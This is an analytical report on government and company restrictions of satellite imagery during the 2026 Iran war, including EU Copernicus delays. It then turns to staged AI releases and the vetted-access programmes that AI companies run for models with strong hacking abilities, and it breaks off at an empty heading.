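The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by attacking Israel and American bases in the Gulf states. Over the next five weeks, Planet Labs, which photographs almost all land on Earth every day, went from briefly delaying the release of images to withholding them indefinitely.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet delays new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours |
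| 9 March | Planet extends the delay to 14 days and covers more of the region |
| 4 April | Planet withholds images indefinitely, back to 9 March |
| Early July | Planet restores access to Middle East images |
| Early October | An image reseller reports that restricted zones have shrunk |
| Early December | Companies still limit images of the region |

Planet said in March that it was extending its delay on Middle East images to stop adversaries from using them to attack the United States and its allies (Arab News, *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). The longer delay covered all of Iran, nearby allied bases, the Gulf states and existing conflict zones. Planet consulted "experts inside and outside of government" before deciding, according to Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions*.

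How much a delay in releasing images protects a target depends on whether the target can move. A ship or a mobile air defence battery has plenty of time to move in four days, but a runway will be in the same place after fourteen. After a strike, images of a base also show an attacker which missiles hit and which buildings still stand. A longer delay makes more sense for keeping back this information, although each extra day protects less as crews repair the damage.

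The April decision went much further. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). Planet expected to withhold them until the conflict ended. Until then, it would release images case by case, for urgent and "mission-critical" needs or in the public interest.

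Kruczek describes this as a "managed access model". It covered Planet's daily images, with pixels of 3 to 5 m, and the sharper images from its SkySat satellites, with pixels under 1 m. Planet had not explained who would decide what counted as mission-critical or what the public interest meant. A newspaper could request an image but could not tell in advance whether it would qualify.

Because of the start date, Planet also withdrew some images it should already have released. Under the 14-day delay, images taken between 9 and 21 March would have been available by 4 April. Anyone who had downloaded them could presumably keep them. The hold mainly affected people who only later realised they needed a particular image, such as an investigator who learned of a strike weeks after it happened.

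### What Vantor did

*US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported on 10 March that both companies were delaying or blocking images from the region. Vantor gave a different explanation for its restrictions. It told Reuters in April that the US government had not contacted it, and that it had for years reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts.

Its controls could limit who ordered new images or bought existing ones. They applied to places where American and allied forces were "actively operating" or that adversaries were "actively" targeting. Because the limits depended on the customer as well as the place, a government or a regular military buyer might keep access to an image that a newspaper could not get.

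Planet said the government had asked every provider, but Vantor said nobody had contacted it. The request may not have reached Vantor when it answered, or Planet may have misunderstood how widely officials had sent it. A published order would have settled the question. BlackSky, the third large American supplier of optical images, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### Where things stood in December

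SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring its Middle East images, but customers still had trouble after that. On 6 October, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, from the American reseller Apollo Mapping, told clients that "no-go security zones", some of them in Europe and North America, had blocked orders for sharp images and elevation models over the previous six months. It said the zones had "shrunk significantly" as tensions eased over the previous few weeks.

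Apollo Mapping sells images, so it had a reason to encourage new orders, but it would also have been among the first to know which orders suppliers were filling. Other evidence suggests that images of the Gulf were reaching the press again. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), published in November, included a Planet picture of a Saudi airport taken on 18 September and credited to Reuters.

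The restrictions had not ended, however. According to a New York Times video from that month, summarised in Abdel-Ghani's article, the limits had spread across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported on 30 November that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where images help people assess harm to civilians. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), also drawing on the New York Times, still described the limits in the present tense. Most likely, the companies were blocking less than in April but had not gone back to normal sales.

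The danger to American troops doesn't easily explain the continued limits on Gaza and Lebanon, since Abdel-Ghani notes that the restricted areas include places where US forces are not officially stationed. Planet's original reason also covered allies and civilians, so it could extend to Israeli soldiers. But that reason would justify withholding images of almost any war in which an ally takes part.

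### What journalists could no longer check

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Donald Trump denied that the United States was responsible. Reporters at the New York Times, the Washington Post, the BBC and the investigative group Bellingcat used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and concluded from videos that it was probably an American Tomahawk missile, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

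The images helped because they showed the surroundings as well as the school. Merlyn Thomas of the BBC said Planet's sharp pictures let her team analyse several strikes on the school and on the military base next to it. Kruczek adds that CBS News used them to show destroyed structures inside the base's compound. A video of the ruined school alone would not have shown that it stood beside a target American planners might have chosen deliberately.

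Journalists got these pictures because the strike happened a week before Planet's first delay. If it had happened on 10 March, Planet's rules would have had the company release the first image on 24 March and withhold it again from 4 April, unless it approved a special request. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said that a two-week delay mainly made investigators less certain at first. They could still use older images and videos from the ground, but would have to qualify their findings until they could see the site.

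Early uncertainty matters in a war because governments make their first denials within days. When asked about the school, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that open sources were "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". But in this case, reporters using open sources reached the right answer before the military announced one.

Other people also lost access. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, said that Planet's images also help people follow refugees, assess damage and monitor farming. Abdel-Ghani describes a tool from 2023 that combines free European images with sharper American ones to monitor destruction in Gaza. A free image with 10 m pixels may show that a building has changed, but you need a sharper one to tell whether the building is a clinic or a warehouse, or to guess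 what kind of weapon hit it.

Samson thought the hold was more likely to affect what Americans understood about the war than what happened on the battlefield. There is some support for this, because images from the first days had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. But Iran could learn from a picture of a damaged hangar that its missile hit, just as voters could learn that officials have played down the damage. The government could want to withhold the picture for either reason, and the restriction would look the same.

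### Who could still get images

The Washington Post documented damage to American bases in May even though American images were unavailable. It identified at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 military sites in six Gulf states, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). The Post's reporters worked out which locations were shown in 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published, and checked 109 of them against free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites.

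That investigation also shows that Iran could still inspect some of the results of its attacks despite the restriction, because Iranian media published satellite pictures of damaged bases. The pictures do not show how quickly Iran received them, which matters most for attacks on moving targets, or whether it could have had more without the restriction.

The substitute had a drawback for journalists, who had to start from pictures that one side in the war had chosen. Iran had a strong incentive to publish images of damaged American bases and little incentive to publish images of its own failed strikes. The Post could use free Sentinel-2 images to check that damage was real, but their 10 m pixels make them poorly suited to finding smaller damage that nobody has pointed out.

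Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the Office of Space Commerce, told the New York Times that China could easily get around the American limits by supplying its own images of the same areas, according to a summary by NEWSru.co.il. American officials said that Iran had images from Chinese companies before and after a strike in Jordan on 17 July, according to The Moscow Times' *Китай передал Ирану спутниковые снимки перед ударом по базе США в Иордании* (2026).

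The restrictions can still make an adversary's work harder. An Iranian officer who relies on a Chinese supplier depends on what that supplier chooses to sell and how fast it delivers. Planet also covers so much ground every day that it may photograph something a Chinese satellite misses. This is a reasonable argument for briefly delaying images of places where troops are at risk. It is much less convincing as an argument for withholding images of a whole region indefinitely, which adds little protection against someone with another source but leaves a newspaper without one unable to see most of what it could before.

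The harm to American companies also lasts longer. Experts cited by Abdel-Ghani warned that the restrictions could send customers to Chinese rivals. A Gulf government that cannot buy images during a war on its own territory has reason to sign its next contract with a supplier outside Washington's influence. Once enough customers have switched, another American request to withhold images will hide less from them.

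### Why the companies agreed

Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor conflicts, says American officials' requests carry weight with imagery companies because "the American government is their biggest customer" (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026, *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*). "You take Caesar's coin, you play by Caesar's rules," an industry source told Breaking Defense in 2021, commenting on the National Reconnaissance Office's draft contract.

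Planet's recent business fits this explanation. Kruczek reports that the company set up an advisory board on defence and intelligence in February 2026 and described customers in those fields as a main source of growth. It had won a $12.8 million award from the mapping agency to monitor ships with AI, and its revenue in one quarter was $81.3 million. It had also joined a missile defence contract with a ceiling of $151 billion, which limits total spending under the contract and is not a sum promised to Planet.

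These figures do not show how much Planet would have lost by refusing, or that anyone threatened it. The company may have believed its images put soldiers in danger, as its two earlier delays suggest. It may also have thought refusing would lead to a formal order or tighter regulation. Planet's share price rose by more than 16% around the time of the April announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the lost sales to outweigh the benefits of working closely with the government.

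A government can influence a company that depends on its contracts without threatening it, because the company has to consider how a refusal would affect its next contract. Officials know this when they make a request. A company can refuse more freely if more of its income comes from other customers.

### Order, purchase and request compared

| | Order | Purchase | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Licence condition in Tiers 2 and 3 | A contract | The company's consent |
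| Publicity | No duty to announce it | Officials and the company confirmed the 2001 deal | Planet told its customers |
| Time limit | "Shortest period necessary", with no maximum | Renewal every month in 2001 | End of the conflict, in Planet's 2026 notice |
| Appeal | No listed appeal within the Commerce Department; a lawsuit is possible | Little for outsiders to challenge | No official decision to appeal against |
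| Who keeps access | Depends on the terms; an order can stop collection altogether | The buyer and anyone it chooses to share with | The company and customers it approves |

On paper, an order has the most safeguards. A cabinet secretary has to take responsibility for it, state the interest at risk and keep the restriction narrow. A newspaper could also challenge the order in court. These safeguards and the exemption for Tier 1 companies help explain why no administration seems to have wanted to use one.

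A purchase is limited in a different way, by its price. The mapping agency had to decide every month whether the images were still worth paying for, which gave it a reason to stop even though nobody outside the agency could force it to. Ukraine's experience shows the drawback of then relying on the buyer for images, since the buyer can use its control over access for purposes unrelated to protecting its own troops.

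A request costs the government nothing and can reach companies in every tier. It also leaves responsibility unclear. If a newspaper complains, officials can say that the company made the decision, and the company can say that officials asked for it. A court might still treat the request as censorship, but the newspaper would have to prove that officials had backed it with threats.

Foreign governments may have a stronger claim to images when a company withholds them on request than when it is ordered to. American licences in all three tiers require the company to offer a foreign government the data it has collected over that government's territory, without delay and on reasonable terms, unless the law or the licence forbids supplying it. A shutter control order would normally fall under that exception, but a voluntary hold does not seem to. Saudi Arabia could therefore have argued in April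 that Planet still owed it images of Saudi Arabia. The rule gives no right to images to journalists or to the people whose homes appear in them.

The balance between these methods may soon change, because the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate commercial satellite imaging, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. Contract terms could bind Tier 1 companies, which the government cannot restrict by order. They could also include a deadline and a duty to tell the public, neither of which the licensing rules require. But if the plan only makes requests binding, the companies will lose the ability to refuse and their customers will gain nothing.

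## Can a free public archive be delayed for security reasons?

Governments can also restrict images they own and normally give away. Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme, lets anyone download images from its Sentinel satellites for free, as the US government does with Landsat. In 2025 and 2026 the EU began releasing images of several conflict zones a day late, mostly without telling users.

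### How open Copernicus is

The restrictions affect two types of satellite, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2. Sentinel-2 is a pair of identical satellites that photograph the land in 13 colour bands, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). Sentinel-1 carries synthetic aperture radar. People mostly use the images to study slow changes. For example, the European Commission's *Low Danube water levels in Eastern Europe* (2026) used a Sentinel-2 image to show the effects of a long drought.

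EU law makes Copernicus data free and open but has always allowed exceptions for security. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* explains that the Commission may withhold data whose release could put the EU or a member state at risk, but should disrupt users as little as possible. Under a separate procedure from 2021, the EU's foreign policy chief can propose a restriction, with an impact assessment, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then decides.

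Copernicus officially aims to publish Sentinel images within 24 hours, but it is usually much faster. For most of 2023, Sentinel-1 images appeared in less than three hours on average. A 24-hour delay therefore makes users wait at least as long as the official target for every image.

### The first gaps, over the Red Sea

In March 2025 the United States began a campaign of strikes against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships. Over the next few weeks, people who followed the war noticed that Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea were missing. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found that the images were appearing 24 to 48 hours late. ESA referred questions to the Commission, whose spokesman replied that the images "are still accessible", which was true of images a day or two old but did not explain the gaps.

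Hunterbrook suspected that the EU wanted to protect Operation Aspides, its naval mission in the area, which escorts merchant ships. New images of the area were missing on 28 April, the day the mission announced that an Italian warship had escorted a French-owned vessel. This is weak evidence, because if the delay applied every day, images would be missing on the day of any escort. The location is better evidence, because the EU now delays images of parts of the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman, and the mission's area includes all three, according to EU Reporter's *Red Sea* (2026).

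The Houthis may have had another source of images. That April, the US State Department accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, of supporting Houthi attacks, according to SpaceDaily's *US says China satellite company aiding attacks by Yemen's Huthis* (2025). The company denied doing business with the Houthis. Stefano Ritondale, a former US Army officer, told Hunterbrook that the delay could still help by leaving the Houthis with fewer and poorer images.

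But Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that the delay never applied to Sentinel-1 radar images of the Red Sea. Radar is good at detecting ships, so the Houthis could have downloaded fresh images from the EU itself to find them.

### A decision published and withdrawn

On 26 May 2026 the United States asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to delay images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The request came during a ceasefire in the Iran war, according to Ars Technica's *European Union grants US request to restrict satellite images* (2026). A committee of member states supported the request on 10 June. The Council agreed on 13 July, seven weeks after the request and about a week after American strikes on Iran resumed.

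The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) covers both Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2. Its coordinates enclose about 100,000 square kilometres of sea east of Oman, roughly the size of Iceland. The stated aim was to keep other states and armed groups from using the images to threaten the interests of the EU, its members or their allies. The decision sets no end date or review date. Geoawesome noted that the public documents gave no evidence that anyone had used Sentinel images in this way.

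The EU's official journal published the decision on 14 July, and the delay began the next day. Two weeks later, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication null and void. The correction did not withdraw the decision itself, and the images kept arriving a day late.

### How Bellingcat found the other delays

In October 2026 Bellingcat reported that the Gulf of Oman was one of four regions with delayed images. The delay covering Gaza had been in place for seven months without any announcement.

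| Region | Start of delay | Satellites affected |
|---|---|---|
| Red Sea | Spring 2025 | Sentinel-2 |
| Gulf of Aden and western Arabian Sea | 2025 | Sentinel-2 |
| Eastern Mediterranean, all of Gaza, parts of Israel and the West Bank | 28 March 2026 | Both |
| Gulf of Oman | 15 July 2026 | Both |

Copernicus divides its images into square tiles, and Williams checked when images of each tile became available. The border between a delayed tile and a normal one runs through Hebron, a Palestinian city in the West Bank. A satellite photographed the city on 26 October, but users could not get the image of the western half until the next day.

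The tile comparison is good evidence of a deliberate delay, though it can't show who ordered it or why. Images can also be missing because of processing errors, manoeuvres to avoid debris or satellite faults, according to Sentinel Hub, a service that distributes them. But a satellite fault would be unlikely to stop at a tile border, and none of these problems would keep delaying the same tiles by a day for months.

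An EU spokesperson told Bellingcat that the delay was meant to "mitigate possible threats" from the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours, and had nothing to do with events in Gaza. Member states make such decisions unanimously, and the delays last as long as necessary. The spokesperson would not say whether this delay was meant to protect American ships in the eastern Mediterranean.

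On 5 November the Commission acknowledged that it had "restrictive measures" in place but did not confirm where, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). It said such procedures stay secret unless the Council decides otherwise, and declined to comment on the withdrawal in July. One possible explanation is that somebody published the July decision by mistake.

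### What a day's delay hides

A delay protects ships because they move. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 83 km in three hours and 670 km in a day. Someone with a three-hour-old image would have to search a circle of about 22,000 square kilometres to be sure of finding the ship. With a day-old image, the circle grows to about 1.4 million square kilometres, 64 times as large. The real difference is smaller because ships tend to follow known routes. Many merchant ships also broadcast their position, so the delay matters most for warships that keep theirs secret.

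A delay does less to protect ships that stay in one place, because a ship that stays at anchor for several days will still be there when the image comes out. *Eye in the sky* (Hilotin, 2026) describes a Sentinel-2 image that showed 19 pairs of ships transferring energy cargoes near the Omani port of Sohar, which lies west of the zone in the Council's decision.

A day's delay hides even less on land, because buildings and bases don't move. Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron shortly before the satellite passed over in October, and the delay kept reporters from checking the damage that day. Sentinel-2 tiles are about 110 km wide, so the EU may have delayed images of Gaza and half of Hebron only because they share a tile with the sea. If so, it could release the land portion of the tile without revealing any ship's position.

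Most other uses of the images would still be possible with a delay. Undark's *In Gaza, Satellites Show 157,200 Damaged or Destroyed Buildings* (2024) describes how two researchers used Sentinel images to estimate that about half of Gaza's buildings had probably been damaged or destroyed by mid-January 2024. CMES, a centre for Middle Eastern studies at Lund University, compared farmland in central Gaza every February from 2021 to 2024. Neither project would have lost much by getting its images a day late. Emergency teams would lose more if a flood or an earthquake struck an area where images were delayed.

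A full block, such as Planet's indefinite hold on Middle East images, would have stopped both projects. It can also prevent investigations long after an attack, since investigators can usually wait a day for an image but not until a war ends. Emily Tripp of Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, told Columbia Journalism Review that Planet's images had helped identify the Israeli vehicles probably responsible for killing a Reuters journalist in Lebanon in 2023.

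A delay also spares officials from judging who deserves access. Planet had to decide which requests were urgent or in the public interest, while the EU treats a newspaper, a farmer and a navy alike. A short delay is therefore a better way to separate harmful uses from harmless ones if only the harmful uses need fresh images.

### Why the secrecy matters

People can plan around a delay if they know about it. Otherwise, they may mistake it for a technical fault or conclude that the satellite took no picture. After the July decision, the industry analyst Aravind Ravichandran pointed out that companies that build products on Copernicus data also need to know how long a restriction can last, who can request one and how much evidence a request requires.

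Secretly granting an American request would be especially awkward for European companies that sell images. Some energy traders, insurers and shipping companies had switched to them after Planet and Vantor restricted access, according to *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman*, a summary by Ukraine's space centre of a SpaceNews report. The European companies present themselves as independent of the United States, and customers may now wonder whether their images could be delayed too.

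The Commission's reason for the delays is plausible. EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2026), the EU naval mission, told shipping companies in June that Iran's attacks had reached targets in Turkey and in Cyprus, an EU member. Publishing the delayed zones could also reveal to an enemy where European or allied ships are likely to be, which is a reason to keep them secret. But anyone can find the zones by checking which tiles arrive late, and a navy looking for targets has more reason to check than most users. Secrecy therefore keeps the public uninformed and does little to mislead an enemy.

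It is also hard to tell whether a delay is still needed. By 8 June 2026 the naval mission had counted 252 days without an incident in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, yet Bellingcat found in October that the delays there were still in place. The Iran war may have justified keeping them, but no outsider can check whether officials considered the question.

Geoawesome proposed that the EU publish each delay's general area, start date and review schedule, and let an independent body check whether the delay is still necessary. An expiry date would help more, because a delay would end unless the EU's governments agreed again to keep it. Temporary conditions on American satellite licences similarly lapse after a year unless a department makes the case for keeping them.

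### Which AI risks fade with time?

A satellite image of a ship becomes less dangerous on its own as the ship moves away. An AI model can do as much after six months on the developer's computers as on the first day, so delaying its release reduces the danger only if the people it could harm become better protected in the meantime.

Delay can work for software flaws. If a new model is good at finding them, its developer can hold it back while software companies fix the flaws it has found, and perhaps give defenders early access to look for more. Once users have installed the fixes, an attacker gains little by finding the same flaws. Security researchers already handle individual flaws this way, telling the software's maker privately and publishing the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. The deadline presses the maker to finish the fix and lets everyone know when the secrecy will end.

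The delay gives only partial protection, because some hospital equipment and factory controls go years without an update. The model can also find flaws in software that people write after its release. Defenders would have to keep using it to check new code, so the delay helps most with old flaws.

For other dangers, a delay protects only a particular event. Postponing a voice-cloning tool until after an election protects that election but not the next one. Instructions for making a dangerous virus are useful to an attacker for much longer. A delay would help if governments used the time to develop vaccines or to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, but those measures could take years, and open-weight models may match the delayed model within months.

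Delays also hurt harmless users more in AI than in satellite imaging. Climate scientists lose almost nothing when an image arrives a day late, but a model released six months late may already be well behind its rivals. A developer therefore needs a specific reason to expect that waiting will help, such as a list of flaws that software companies are repairing. If the danger will be just as great in a year, the developer has to decide whether to restrict the dangerous ability for as long as it offers the model.

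## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest models?

Hacking was one of the abilities that AI companies restricted in 2026 based on who the user was. The strongest models had become good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who want to fix the flaws and people who want to break in. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by giving the public models that refuse or divert risky security requests, and giving customers who passed certain checks models that answer more of them.

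### A head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

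Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use in total, an average of about $2 million each.

The aim was to give defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool for finding them. This head start is temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. In August, OpenAI gave the same reason for its own programme, which aims to equip defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale".

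By then OpenAI had partly caught up. Early that month it delayed its next model, Astra, because tests showed critical hacking abilities. This was two months after Anthropic's forecast and four months after the launch of Glasswing. OpenAI restricted Astra too, so defenders outside the two companies' programmes did not immediately face an unrestricted rival model. The episode still suggests that a head start lasts months rather than years.

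### From invited partners to applicants

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many were in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

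A week later Anthropic split its strongest model into two products. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, has safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology that automatically reroute risky requests. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic has kept this split since, except when a US government order made it suspend both models.

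The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards hinder users who mean no harm. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards stepped in. The safeguards have very little effect on scientists doing that kind of work, but they block much of a security tester's job.

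Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, as well as organisations.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. Each can have up to 75 users.
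- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users per organisation. Glasswing members move into this tier.

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a recent report, work contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government review every application for Specialized Access together.

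Approved users still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier. The programme loosens only the safeguards on hacking, and biologists have to apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, and let in more people from the start (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was adding tiers that required stricter identity checks for access to stronger abilities (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Users in the top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work.

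OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a set of rules from June, lets individuals and organisations request access. OpenAI may ask what security work they do and which OpenAI accounts they will use. It then considers their identity, the risk, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access. Signing a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval for the most specialised model.

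In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for tasks closer to attacking. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that both require identity checks, continuous monitoring, a binding agreement and, since September, a physical security key. It also reports a test of security requests that the public model almost always refuses. Standard GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them, the Daybreak Blue version about 2%, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older specialised model, 57.3%.

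Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says that Blue removes the system-level guardrails on hacking, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says that it keeps system-level safeguards. The test supports Infosecurity Magazine's account, at least for the riskiest requests. Blue may still help with ordinary defensive work that the test did not cover.

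The lower tier, Blue, has since become less useful. OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest strong model, as having standard safeguards for Blue users, so only Red access reduces the model's refusals. Users need a separate approval on top of Red for GPT-6 Cyber, the latest specialised model. As the general models have become more capable, OpenAI has asked users for more proof before loosening the models' safeguards.

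OpenAI has also used limited previews, in which a small group gets a new model before everyone else. When it introduced GPT-5.6 in the summer, OpenAI said it was starting with a few trusted partners at the US government's request and had told the government about their participation. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* says the government had also approved them. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, the partners could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool but not ChatGPT. OpenAI later opened it to ChatGPT users.

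A preview withholds the model from everyone outside a chosen group, whatever they want to do with it. A student who wanted help with an essay had to wait for GPT-5.6, just as a hacker did. Such a restriction is easier to justify for a few weeks of testing than permanently.

### Terms of access

The table compares the four programmes. Prices are for a million tokens that the customer sends and a million that the model writes. A dash means that no public rule is known on that point.

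| | Project Glasswing, at launch | Anthropic's verification programme, late 2026 | OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations behind critical software | Paying individuals and organisations that do security work | Individuals and organisations that do authorised security work | A small group of partners |
| Checks | Anthropic's security requirements | Identity and account security; proof of experience or government review for higher tiers | Identity, intended use and account security | OpenAI told the US government who was taking part |
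| What it unlocks | Mythos Preview | Fewer blocks on security work, including on Mythos 5.2 | Fewer refusals and, in Red, specialised models | GPT-5.6 before its general release |
| What the company logs | – | Use of Mythos, for 30 days by default; some customers are exempt | Continuous monitoring; no automatic exemption from data storage | – |
| Cost | Free credits, then $25 and $125 | No entry fee; $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 | No entry fee listed | $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
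| After a refusal | – | New application after seven days; no appeal listed | No appeal listed | – |

Price has quickly become less of a barrier. Having Mythos Preview read 10 million tokens of code and write a million tokens of findings would have cost a firm $375 once the free credits ran out. The same job cost $150 with Mythos 5, at the rates Anthropic announced in June, and costs $120 with Mythos 5.2. A small company could afford that, so the main obstacles are now the checks and the need for skilled staff to deal with the results.

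Checks on applicants are supposed to keep the wrong people out, while logging requests lets the company notice if an approved user starts attacking someone else's systems. But the logs may describe unrepaired flaws in a bank's or hospital's systems, so they are a tempting target for thieves. Anthropic lets some customers opt out of storage and is working on a system that would keep the data on the customer's own servers.

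### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By early June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, about 200 per organisation in some eight weeks. This is strong evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but the figure does not show how many flaws were fixed. An attacker who later gets a similar model could still exploit any that were left unfixed.

Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding software flaws to dealing with them. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write a fix that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by three security organisations warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI could exploit flaws faster than anyone could patch them.

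The best figure for repairs comes from a different product, Claude Security, which scans code and suggests fixes. CyberScoop reports that customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, patching 10,000 would take about 14 weeks, though the two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty. The result shows that AI can speed up repairs, but it doesn't support restricting the strongest model, because Claude Security ran at the time on Claude Opus 4.8, which is open to the public.

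The companies have put some money into the slower steps. Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced a further $35 million, in credits, for finding and patching flaws in such software. It also announced that Claude Security customers on Enterprise plans could run scans with Mythos 5. These customers could have the restricted model check their code but could not give it arbitrary instructions.

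These figures do not measure how many attacks the head start prevented. Measuring that would require comparing attacks on software that Glasswing partners scanned with attacks on similar software they did not scan. Even if the comparison found fewer attacks on the scanned software, a wider release with safeguards might have protected more people.

### When the safeguards are not ready

A company that offers one version of a model to the public and another to vetted users depends on the public version's safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its safeguards were too weak for its next models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. In the same passage, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces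 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he added that the pause delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

The release pause has no set end date and lasts until Anthropic itself decides that the filters are good enough. Johnson says the pause is six weeks long, but that figure comes from a separate decision about training. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

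Fable 5.2 stayed on sale, and the wording does not stop Anthropic from giving a newer model to vetted customers. If Anthropic did that, the gap between those customers and the public would widen for as long as the pause lasted. That would help defenders in the programme and disadvantage those outside it.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between training runs and was presenting it as a safety measure. That suspicion is less plausible for the release pause, since the company loses sales by holding back a finished product. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model's filters, so they have to rely on the company's explanation for the delay.

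Amodei (2026) wants other companies to follow, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside each company. These evaluators could check whether a developer's filters justified a pause and whether they were good enough to end one.

### Who chooses the defenders

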